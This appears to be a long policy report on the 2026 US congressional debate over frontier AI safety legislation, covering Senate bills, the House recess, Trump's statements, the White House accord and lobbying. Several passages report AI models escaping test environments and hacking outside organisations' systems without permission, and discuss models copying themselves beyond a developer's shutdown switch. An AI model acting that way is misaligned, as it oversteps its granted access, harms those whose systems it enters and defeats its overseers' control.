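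Aides said the new bill built on one that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, never became law. It would have had companies certify for themselves that their highest-risk AI systems met federal standards.

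The senators had only about three weeks to act. Congress had not yet returned from its summer break on 10 September, and the week of 28 September was the Senate's last in session before the election, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Gold's sources thought the senators might introduce the bill as early as the week of 14 September, and AI companies and advocacy groups were already giving Senate staff comments on the draft. Some of the new urgency came from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and warned that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

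The two main negotiators described the bill's scope differently. Cruz posted that it would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Klobuchar spoke more broadly of "commonsense guardrails" for the risks of AI systems. If the bill covered only the risks Cruz named, it was much narrower than OpenAI's June blueprint, which also covers cyberattacks and loss of human control. It would also not have addressed incidents like those that had alarmed Congress that summer, in which models broke into computer systems. But Cruz's post was short, and the draft may have covered more.

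Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), citing a Senate aide and a lobbyist, reported on 15 September that negotiators were debating a "duty of care" for AI companies. The companies would have to show that they were taking reasonable precautions to keep their tools from causing harm, and the commerce secretary could request proof.

The idea comes from negligence law, where a person who fails to take reasonable care can be liable for the resulting harm. A court usually decides what was reasonable after the harm, but under the plan Reuters described, the secretary could ask beforehand. Suppose a developer's own tests showed that a new model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus. The secretary could ask what the company had done about it, and the company might answer with test results for the filters that block such requests. Congress would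 not have to specify filters or any other particular safeguard in the law.

This flexibility is useful in a field where safeguards change every few months, but it leaves a lot undecided. There are few established standards for judging frontier developers' precautions, so "reasonable" might come to mean whatever most of them already do. The Commerce Department would need staff who could judge whether an answer was good.

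The duty's effect would also depend on what the secretary could do about a bad answer. If the secretary could only ask, a company with weak safeguards would risk little more than embarrassment. Power to stop a release would make the duty stricter than OpenAI's blueprint, which leaves that decision to the developer. Either power might have gone unused, because the secretary serves in the president's Cabinet and Trump opposed new AI rules.

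### Why the talks stalled

The disagreements became public within a day of Gold's first report. Gold's second article, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026), reported on 11 September that lawmakers differed over how far the bill should go. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Commerce Committee's lead Democrat, had posted her concerns on X two days earlier.

Cantwell was not part of the negotiations, though she had given feedback in the past. She opposed a light-touch approach and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. In a floor speech on 15 September, she asked for strong federal standards with independent testing. The duty of care that Reuters described might not have satisfied her, because the company itself would supply the proof.

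Republicans had a majority on the committee, so Cruz could have sent a bill to the floor without Cantwell's support. The bill would have needed Democratic votes there, and Klobuchar would have had a harder time finding them if Cantwell opposed it. Cruz told reporters on 15 September that his committee was "working hard" on a possible markup, but that the question was whether the two parties could agree.

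Republican leaders were not pressing for a vote either. Thune called the bill the "right approach" but was unsure it would make any progress. John Barrasso of Wyoming, the majority whip, said he did not see a solution that would get a vote, citing the short work period and other legislative priorities. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that day.

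*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that the talks had stopped. Cruz and Klobuchar both said there would be no committee action before the election. Cruz explained that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill", so any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session. He said this frustrated him. The senators had still not introduced a bill two weeks after the date Gold's sources had thought possible, and it was unclear whether they could before the election.

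Preemption was probably one of the obstacles. Cruz said on the Senate floor the same day that federal standards "must also address the burgeoning patchwork of state laws". Cantwell's position left room for Democrats to accept some preemption in return for strong federal rules, and Bullock had been willing to make a similar trade over the FRONTIER Act. But a bill that covered only biological and nuclear threats, and let companies largely define their own duty, would have offered Democrats little in return for giving up the state laws.

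Because of the delay, a markup in a lame-duck session on the usual calendar would leave the committee, both chambers and the president at most five working weeks to finish a bill that no senator had yet introduced.

### Four other proposals

Other senators tried to get around the talks. Their proposals would give the government very different roles.

| Proposal | What developers would have to do | Role of the government | Main step in September |
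|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal, S. 2938 | Take part in federal testing | The Energy Department tests models | The sponsors pressed leaders for a vote |
| Kennedy, AI Emergency Button Act | Build a kill switch into advanced models | Companies, not the government, control the switch | Rand Paul blocked it on 16 September |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Pause advanced development, then get approval before deployment | A new department writes the rules and approves systems | The sponsors unveiled it on 23 September |
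| Warner, Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act | Give access before release, adopt a safety plan and report incidents | A new board in the Commerce Department sets enforceable standards | Ted Cruz blocked it on 29 September |

### The Hawley–Blumenthal letter

S. 2938 had been in the Commerce Committee for a year when its sponsors, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote. Axios reported the letter on 15 September (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The senators wrote that recent hacks of public websites and systems by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubt that AI agents could damage the country's computer infrastructure. They added, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough."

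Senate leaders can bring up a bill that a committee has not approved, so the letter was a way around Cruz's committee. But in the Senate, its success depended on Thune, who was negotiating a different bill and had little floor time before the recess. A contested vote on S. 2938 could have taken up a third of the Senate's remaining weeks.

S. 2938 would make testing compulsory, with daily fines for developers that deployed a system without it. Hawley told Roll Call that the Trump administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it". That understates the change, because the administration's informal testing carried no such penalty.

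In a *Washington Post* opinion article on 29 September, Hawley again called for mandatory testing before deployment on national security grounds and said he planned another bill, on the liability of AI companies. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that at least one Republican, Hawley, supported mandatory tests of frontier models.

### Kennedy's kill switch

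John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a narrower bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States, and the company that built the model would decide when to use it. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, reported on the morning of 16 September that Kennedy would ask for unanimous consent that day but was not sure whether anyone would object. He thought a broader AI bill would be "impossible" before the midterms, and probably in the lame duck too, and that his own idea was the only one Congress could pass soon.

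Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that evening, and the bill did not pass. Kennedy had argued that people must be able to shut down a system that gets out of control, and that recursive self-improvement could, in the worst case, produce one. Paul answered that Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements, according to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He said an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into tools that analyze prescriptions.

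How far Paul's example applies depends on how the bill defines an advanced model. A definition limited to frontier models would exclude a small program that checks prescriptions. A hospital tool that runs on a frontier model is a harder case, because it would stop working if the developer shut the model down. Congress could require notice or a backup, but committees normally work out such details in a markup, and Kennedy's request would have skipped that step.

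Paul also objected to the procedure, telling reporters the next day that it would be "crazy" to impose rules on a whole industry in a single day on the floor. During the floor exchange, he had proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy turned it down because he thought another study would cause more delay.

A switch run by the developer also works well only while the model is confined to computers that the developer controls. If other people have downloaded the model's weights, or if the model has copied itself to outside machines, the developer may be unable to shut it down. A model copying itself in this way is close to the loss of control that Kennedy feared. His bill also relied on a company to notice the danger and give up revenue by acting on it. The House kill-switch bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a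 Texas Republican, would deal with that reliance by letting the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. On 15 September, Lieu urged colleagues to support it.

One senator's objection was enough to block Kennedy's bill, though his office announced afterward, in a news release carried by Targeted News Service, that the "Senate" had blocked it. A single objection is weak evidence of how a vote would have gone. Kennedy's own account of his colleagues is more informative: "There's no appetite in my caucus to do anything", he said, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026).

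Republicans who wanted to act disagreed about where to start. Hawley wanted mandatory federal tests, while Thom Tillis of North Carolina wanted the industry to work out its own rules first, after which Congress could write some of them into law. Even if Cruz and Klobuchar had reached a deal, Thune would have needed votes for it from senators with these views.

### Sanders's ban on superintelligence

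By 10 September, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, was planning a bill to pause AI development. He unveiled it on 23 September with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. Cappelletti (2026) described its terms for the Associated Press in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The bill would permanently prohibit artificial superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy an advanced system. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

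The approval rule is a licensing requirement, which neither OpenAI's blueprint nor the FRONTIER Act includes. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat in the House, had published a similar plan on X by 10 September. He called for certification of new models, a new federal agency, and liability and criminal penalties for companies.

The Sanders–Casar bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or is capable of planning and carrying out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Both parts would be hard to apply. Current models already do better than most people at some tasks and worse at others, so a regulator would have to know which tasks and which people count. Nobody could safely test the second ability in full, so a regulator would have to infer it from smaller tests, such as whether a model can break into protected systems or avoid being shut down.

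The pause would have a more immediate effect than the ban because no one would first have to identify a superintelligence. It could also last a long time. The new department would have Cabinet rank, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026), and its leaders would have to hire staff and write rules before developers could resume.

Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and objected to "playing such games". Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind and spoke only for himself, thought the most likely outcome of the current path was an existential catastrophe. These endorsements show that some employees wanted much more than OpenAI had asked for, but give little indication of how many.

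Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Congress where Republicans controlled both chambers and lawmakers had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Speaker Mike Johnson had already ruled out a moratorium, arguing that the United States would lose its lead over China. The sponsors also announced the bill only five days before the Senate began its last week of work before the election.

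### Briefings and other meetings

Much of the month's discussion took place outside the formal meetings where Congress amends and approves bills. Sanders planned a bipartisan briefing by outside experts for the week of 14 September, in response to the recent security incidents. On 15 September he spoke at the Pro-Human AI Assembly, a Washington conference on AI legislation. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, also spoke there.

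Representative Lori Trahan used the same conference to promote the FRONTIER Act, which she said should "just be the start". She argued that her bill would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, where the public could see the work, instead of in the national security agencies. S. 2938, by contrast, would let the Energy Department classify some of its tests. Secrecy can protect details that would help someone build a weapon, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to judge the quality of the tests.

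In the House, Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, were founding an Innovators Caucus for small AI businesses. They wanted it to start work on a federal framework. Lieu had privately proposed that Democratic leaders create a bipartisan select committee on AI if the party won the House. Either group could help build agreement, but neither was likely to produce a law by December.

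### Warner's bill and Cruz's objection

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, made the last attempt of the month on 29 September, when he asked for unanimous consent to pass a single safety bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which did not yet have a number. In July he had published a much larger package of AI bills that also covered competition, infrastructure and help for displaced workers (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026).

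The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls for AI developers. Frontier developers would have to implement safety plans and give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release. Developers would have to report a safety or security incident within 30 days, or within 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security.

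A board with these powers could tighten its standards as models improved, without waiting for Congress. That would avoid one of the problems with the FRONTIER Act, which lets the government raise its computing threshold but not lower it. The 45-day rule would help less with models that a company uses internally, because the 45 days are tied to a release. The incidents that set off the September debate happened during testing, when there may have been no release date.

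Warner's bill would have given developers a month to report a serious incident, unless it was also an imminent threat to national security. The three state frontier laws and the FRONTIER Act all allow 15 days at most.

Cruz objected. He said he shared the concerns about safety and was still working with Thune and Klobuchar on a bill about catastrophic risk. He gave several reasons for blocking Warner's:

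- It would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department. He preferred a role for "independent judges".
- Federal standards also had to deal with the growing number of different state laws.
- The United States was in an economic and ideological race with China over AI.
- Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner", and a strong bill needed both parties.

The first objection reflects a real disagreement over design, though a smaller one than it sounds. Cruz's own talks reportedly included a new power for the commerce secretary, so he accepted some role for the department. Warner's board would write binding standards in advance, whereas the secretary would ask companies to justify the precautions they had chosen. Cruz may have used "independent judges" to mean courts, which already decide what counts as reasonable care, or outside assessors, like the verification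 organizations in the FRONTIER Act. Democrats who wanted independent testing would find outside assessors much easier to accept.

Cruz's complaint about procedure had some merit, because Warner was asking the Senate to pass a Democratic-backed bill that had not gone through a committee. But Cruz chaired the committee with jurisdiction over the Commerce Department, so he was in a good position to give the bill a hearing. His own negotiations were not very open either. Companies and advocacy groups had seen a draft in early September, but the public had not.

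In their speeches, supporters addressed some of these points. Warner said he had made the request "as pared down as possible" and had not met a senator in either party who thought Congress should do nothing. He argued that if Congress got safety wrong, it might also miss its chance to deal with jobs, liability for AI agents and national security. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a co-sponsor, rejected voluntary rules, asking whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety ahead of shareholder profit. Andy Kim of New Jersey acknowledged that some companies had taken steps to reduce the risks, and said Warner's bill could be part of a broader approach.

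None of this met Cruz's demand on state laws, which gave him a reason to object. A pared-down bill could hardly have met it, because adding preemption would have revived the dispute that had helped defeat the 2025 proposals and risked losing Democrats such as Cantwell.

Schatz told reporters that the Senate should return to Washington if AI caused a "catastrophic event" before the election. Otherwise, he said, Congress should focus on the issue in the lame-duck session. Cruz also expected to hold any markup then.

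## The House recess, the president's position and the White House accord

The House was in recess while the Senate talks stalled. Its members left Washington on 17 September 2026, eight days after OpenAI's request, and did not plan to return until after the election on 3 November. Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, wanted AI companies to take the lead on safety, and President Trump opposed new AI rules. On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord was still voluntary on 5 December, although the companies had their first deadlines by then.

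### Why the House left

House Democrats tried to stop the recess before it began. Solender's *Scoop* (2026) revealed a letter on 11 September that urged Johnson to cancel it because AI required "urgent action". The Democrats argued that members could reasonably differ over how to regulate AI, but not over "the imperative for Congress to act" (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026). On 16 September, 107 House Democrats, about half the party's members, asked Johnson to stay and hold votes on AI safeguards. Stan (2026) reported in *Action, not vacation* that Sam Liccardo, George Whitesides, Ted Lieu and Lori Trahan led the effort. Johnson signaled the same day that the recess would go ahead.

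Solender put the recess at six weeks and the Democrats put it at seven. Election day was 47 days after 17 September, so the difference is mostly rounding. McDaniel (2026), in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*, described the House as having gone home early. If it had stayed until the end of September, as the usual calendar would suggest, it would have had nine more weekdays. Without them, both chambers could act on at most 31 weekdays before 18 December, 24 of them after the election.

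Johnson gave his reasons in two television interviews on 13 September, which Phifer (2026) covered in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*. He told CNN that Congress should resist "imposing some sort of emergency moratorium", and that AI companies could halt their work at any time. He said the companies had "very different ideas on what the guardrails should be" and knew more about the technology than Congress did. On NBC, he accepted that AI needed some safety measures but worried about losing the country's lead over China. He said he would call members back for a vote "if we had a solution".

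The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would allow emergency orders against particular models but contains no general pause, so the warning about a moratorium did not apply to it. Bernie Sanders was planning a bill with a general pause but did not unveil it until ten days later.

Johnson's argument about the lack of agreement was stronger. OpenAI's blueprint would leave the decision to release a model with its developer, whereas Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block a release. But Johnson wanted AI companies to lead, and OpenAI, one of the largest, was asking Congress to do so. It emailed a number of congressional offices on 9 September, urging them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation", according to LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

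It was also unclear how Johnson's "solution" would emerge during a recess, because members normally settle disputes over a bill in hearings and markups, which committees seldom hold while the House is away. Trahan argued that the proposals were ready and only the willpower was missing. Suhas Subramanyam had wanted a September markup of the FRONTIER Act, but neither of the two committees responsible for it appears to have scheduled one.

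House members can get around a Speaker who won't schedule a vote. If 218 of them sign a discharge petition, they can force a bill out of committee, usually after it has been there for 30 legislative days. The Democrats' letter had 107 signatures, less than half of the 218 required, and a petition would have needed some Republicans even if every Democrat had signed.

Johnson gave reporters a further reason after the White House accord. He said advances in the technology had "rendered obsolete" the 2024 report of AI principles and recommendations from a bipartisan House task force led by Jay Obernolte and Lieu, and that consensus was still "elusive" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). That is a fair reason not to legislate from the 2024 report, but a weaker one for leaving the FRONTIER Act in committee, since Obernolte had introduced that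 bill only two months earlier.

### Trump's statements from September to November

On 14 September, the day after Johnson's interviews, Trump posted on Truth Social that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX". He wondered when an industry's leaders had ever asked for regulation that could bankrupt them. He also wrote that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way, and called AI and data centers the greatest engine of economic development in history. In the post, which Solender linked to, Trump did not mention a particular bill or a veto.

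Two weeks later, Trump was willing to talk about safety, as long as the companies handled it. He called the 29 September accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). According to Duball, he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said it was very hard for outsiders to examine such complex models. He expected the Justice Department, the FBI or the CIA to catch anyone who used a model for harm.

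That approach treats the danger mainly as misuse by people. It is less useful when a model breaks into another company's computers during a test, as had happened that summer, because there may be no criminal to arrest.

Vice President JD Vance also said that day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Trump did ask Congress for one piece of AI legislation, a law adopting the term "super intelligence", which he had ordered federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

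Trump sounded more open to rules in early November, saying "I don't mind guardrails" provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, 2026). Then, on 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, 2026).

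The two November remarks are compatible if Trump's "guardrails" meant commitments like those in the accord. Given his audience on 19 November, he may also have been thinking partly of foreign or international rules. His tone had clearly changed since September, when he dismissed the danger altogether, but he had not endorsed a duty that an agency or court could enforce.

The president was open to some federal AI legislation. In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, he had asked his advisers for a legislative proposal. A bill that broadly preempted state laws and put light duties on developers therefore had a better chance of being signed than one like S. 2938, which would require testing and leave state laws in place.

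### How a possible veto shapes the agenda

A president can influence a bill before it reaches the White House by threatening to veto it. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so 146 representatives or 34 senators can sustain one. Republicans held more seats than that in both chambers, so a bill could become law over Trump's veto only if many of them voted against him.

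Leaders from the president's party have little reason to schedule such a vote. It takes up floor time and makes their members choose in public between the president and voters worried about AI. So leaders usually find out what the White House would accept before they bring up a major bill, and negotiators may drop the parts it would reject.

Trump was more likely to sign an AI safety bill that overrode state laws and required little of companies. But the bill needed Democratic votes to meet the Senate's 60-vote rule, and Senate Democrats wanted strong federal duties before they would consider limiting the states. Changes that made a veto less likely could therefore make the bill harder to pass.

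Trump could also kill a bill passed just before adjournment by not signing it. If Congress sent him one on Friday, 18 December, his ten days to sign or veto it would run until 30 December. To keep the chance of an override, Congress would have had to pass the bill earlier or stay in session over Christmas.

It is unclear how much this influenced Johnson in September. He did not cite a veto in his interviews, and Trump's "HOAX" post came a day later. By the lame-duck session, though, leaders could judge Trump's position from two months of his statements.

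### What the six companies signed

The accord, which the White House also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, is two pages long, including a page for signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signers as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" in the title is Trump's name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*. It does not mean the kind of system that Sanders wanted to ban.

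Companies that train and deploy frontier models agreed that they should set up four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks. It should also make sure that its models do not hack or gain access to technical systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
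3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** This independent body also assesses whether the controls are working.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors oversee the work, receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

Suppose a model gets out of its test environment and onto the internet. Under the first layer, the company's monitoring should detect this and staff should stop it. If the alarm fails, the internal team should find out why and have it repaired. The outside auditor could then test the repaired alarm, and the directors would receive the results. If managers wanted to ignore the problem because a release was due, the directors could overrule them.

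The line about hacking followed several such incidents. According to Mascellino, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed testing incidents. The accord covers training as well as deployment, unlike OpenAI's June proposal on incident reporting.

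But reports under the four layers go to the company's own board. OpenAI had asked Congress for clear rules on reporting incidents to the government and for common testing requirements. A board committee that learns of a serious failure can order repairs, but repairs alone do not warn other developers with the same weakness or help the government prepare.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but the companies committed to them regardless.

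In August, the White House had given a handful of technology companies the outline of an earlier voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before wider deployment, but had not published it. LaCasse reports that more than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked for its details, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it under the Freedom of Information Act. The public could at least see what the companies had promised in the accord.

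### The task force and its deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

The accord got its first deadlines two months later, on 3 December, when the White House said the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). The December list has SpaceX in place of xAI, but Musk runs both.

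With the steps in this order, the companies will hire auditors a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. An auditor who starts in December could review a company's organization and gather documents, but might have to judge its controls by the company's own rules. Two auditors could then reach different conclusions about similar safeguards.

The January date also falls four weeks after the 119th Congress ends. Its members had to decide whether to legislate without seeing the standards or knowing whether all six companies had hired auditors on time.

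### What happens to a company that does not comply

The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments. The White House announced no enforcement mechanism, as Duball noted, and the agreement created no new regulatory requirements. A signer that still has no outside auditor on 1 January won't be fined, though it will face bad publicity and perhaps the president's anger.

The government has other ways to pressure a company. In June it used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5, and it can also decide which companies get federal contracts. But officials can use these powers for reasons unrelated to a company's safety record, so a developer cannot easily predict what would happen if it missed an audit.

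Existing law might also apply to a broken promise. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies for deceiving consumers, and it might have a case against a developer that publicly and falsely claimed to have an independent audit. Duball observed that Trump left the commission out when listing the agencies that would deal with misuse. A deception case depends on what a company told the public, so a developer that openly withdrew from the accord would be much harder to sue.

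A statute could penalize noncompliance directly. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, a very large developer that failed to retain a required verification organization could owe up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general could sue even if the administration preferred not to. A statute would also cover developers that had not signed any agreement, and it would stay in force under the next president unless Congress repealed it.

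Listed companies have similar layers of checks on their finances. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 requires them to have an independent audit committee, and at larger companies the outside auditor must also report on internal financial controls. A separate oversight board sets standards for the auditors and inspects their work, and executives who knowingly certify false reports can go to prison. The AI companies agreed to their layers of checks without this outside enforcement.

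### Whether voluntary commitments were enough

The administration's best argument was speed. The companies signed the accord 16 days after Johnson proposed a meeting between Trump, members of Congress and AI executives. The accord's outside auditors are due almost a year before the FRONTIER Act would have required safety frameworks, even if the act had become law in December. A voluntary standard is also easier to change if it turns out to measure the wrong thing.

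Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to the president's leadership. Huang, seated next to Trump at the White House, said trust and innovation did not conflict because "safety is how trust is earned" (Basu). Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrote in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that the document was in many ways a positive step toward a self-regulation standard but left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

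By 5 December, the evidence for the accord was mostly further promises. The companies had accepted deadlines, but the first was more than three weeks away.

The evidence against relying on companies' internal checks was stronger. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Duball's summary of the report adds that, according to company emails, executives wanted faster model testing, which went ahead without proper security checks. Some OpenAI employees saw the danger but could not make the company act. The board committee could help if its directors are willing to delay a product. An outside auditor with no power to stop a release might be in the same position as those employees.

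Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. On 16 September, before the accord, Representatives Don Beyer, Trahan, Lieu and Sara Jacobs had each said that voluntary self-audits were not enough (Stan). The accord partly addresses their objection by adding an outside auditor, but it is still voluntary. OpenAI signed more voluntary commitments after telling Congress on 9 September that such commitments were no longer enough.

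Critics could also argue that the accord took pressure off Congress, and the way its backers presented it gives that argument some support. Basu wrote that the accord made self-regulation Washington's response to the safety failures, and that Sacks treated the matter as settled. After the signing, a Republican leader who did not want a vote could say that the companies were already acting on safety.

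The accord did not cause the September delay, though it may have made a longer one easier to defend. The House had left 12 days before the signing, and Senate talks between Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had already stalled for lack of bipartisan agreement. Two signers, Amodei and Zuckerberg, called the accord a start, and its text leaves room for later legislation.

### Two Democratic proposals on 7 October

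Two Democrats published proposals during the October recess. On 7 October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a governance framework with six principles for dealing with catastrophic risks and other harms from AI. She wanted them to guide legislation and executive action, according to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

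Cantwell had criticized the Cruz–Klobuchar talks in September without publishing a full alternative. The framework gave negotiators something more definite to compare with Cruz's draft. But it was a set of principles, and much of what the two sides had been arguing about could be settled only in bill text, such as how far federal law should displace state law and what a regulator could order a company to do.

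The same day, a House Democrat released a discussion draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers for damages (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

At present, someone who sues usually has to prove that the developer was negligent and that this caused the harm. If a model escaped from a test and shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital might struggle to prove either, because the developer would hold most of the records and could argue that nobody had foreseen what the model would do. Congress could help the hospital by making the developer prove it had been careful, or by making it pay even if it had been.

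Companies were already facing this uncertainty. Duball reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws applied to harm from chatbots. OpenAI faced a class-action suit in San Francisco over its models' intrusion into Hugging Face. The plaintiffs relied on California's computer fraud law and argued that the models' autonomous actions did not excuse OpenAI.

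Liability rules would not require Congress to create a regulator or choose technical standards, and the prospect of paying damages could make a company more careful before it releases a model. They work less well for the largest disasters, where the damage could exceed what the company can pay. Still, the idea had some support in both parties. Josh Hawley had said in September that he was planning his own liability bill.

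## Lobbying, campaign money and the November election

Congress was away for all of October 2026, but AI companies kept lobbying its members. Political groups funded by AI investors and executives tried to influence the November election. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. As of 5 December, OpenAI did not appear to have publicly endorsed a federal frontier bill. On 30 November, its leaders proposed that AI companies agree among themselves on limits to what their models can do.

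### OpenAI's lobbying after its request

In September Lehane promised that OpenAI would support serious proposals "even when they are not exactly what we would have designed". That left the company free to back almost any of the pending bills. It seems to have neither endorsed nor opposed any of them in public, and the closest it came to an endorsement was Lehane's praise in July for the Obernolte–Trahan draft. OpenAI may have given committees its views privately. But S. 2938, the FRONTIER Act and Mark Warner's bill differed on who would test models and whether states could keep their laws, and no sponsor could tell colleagues that OpenAI wanted their version. In California, by contrast, the company had endorsed four bills by number.

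OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending to a record $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the *Financial Times*. Google and Microsoft still spent more over the same six months, at about $6.5 million and about $5 million respectively.

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million combined on lobbying from July to September, the period covered by the latest filings, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). That was 22% more than in the second quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta alone spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company.

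These counts don't quite match. A 22% rise to $7.5 million implies about $6.1 million in the second quarter. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $3.17 million, which would leave nearly $3 million for Nvidia. But it also reports that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia. The two counts probably treat some payments differently, so the trend is more reliable than the exact totals.

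Lobbying disclosures list the subjects and bills a company discussed but not which side it took, so a rise in spending can't show whether OpenAI was lobbying for a strong bill or a weak one. Anthropic was lobbying too, and wanted stricter rules than any Republican leader had accepted. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI therefore overstated the case when he told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability".

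According to Gold's headline, the laboratories were also discussing antitrust law. They wanted to know whether competitors could legally agree to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat a pact between rivals to limit output as illegal without weighing its benefits. A pact to delay better AI models could look similar, even if its purpose was safety. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on roughly this theory, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

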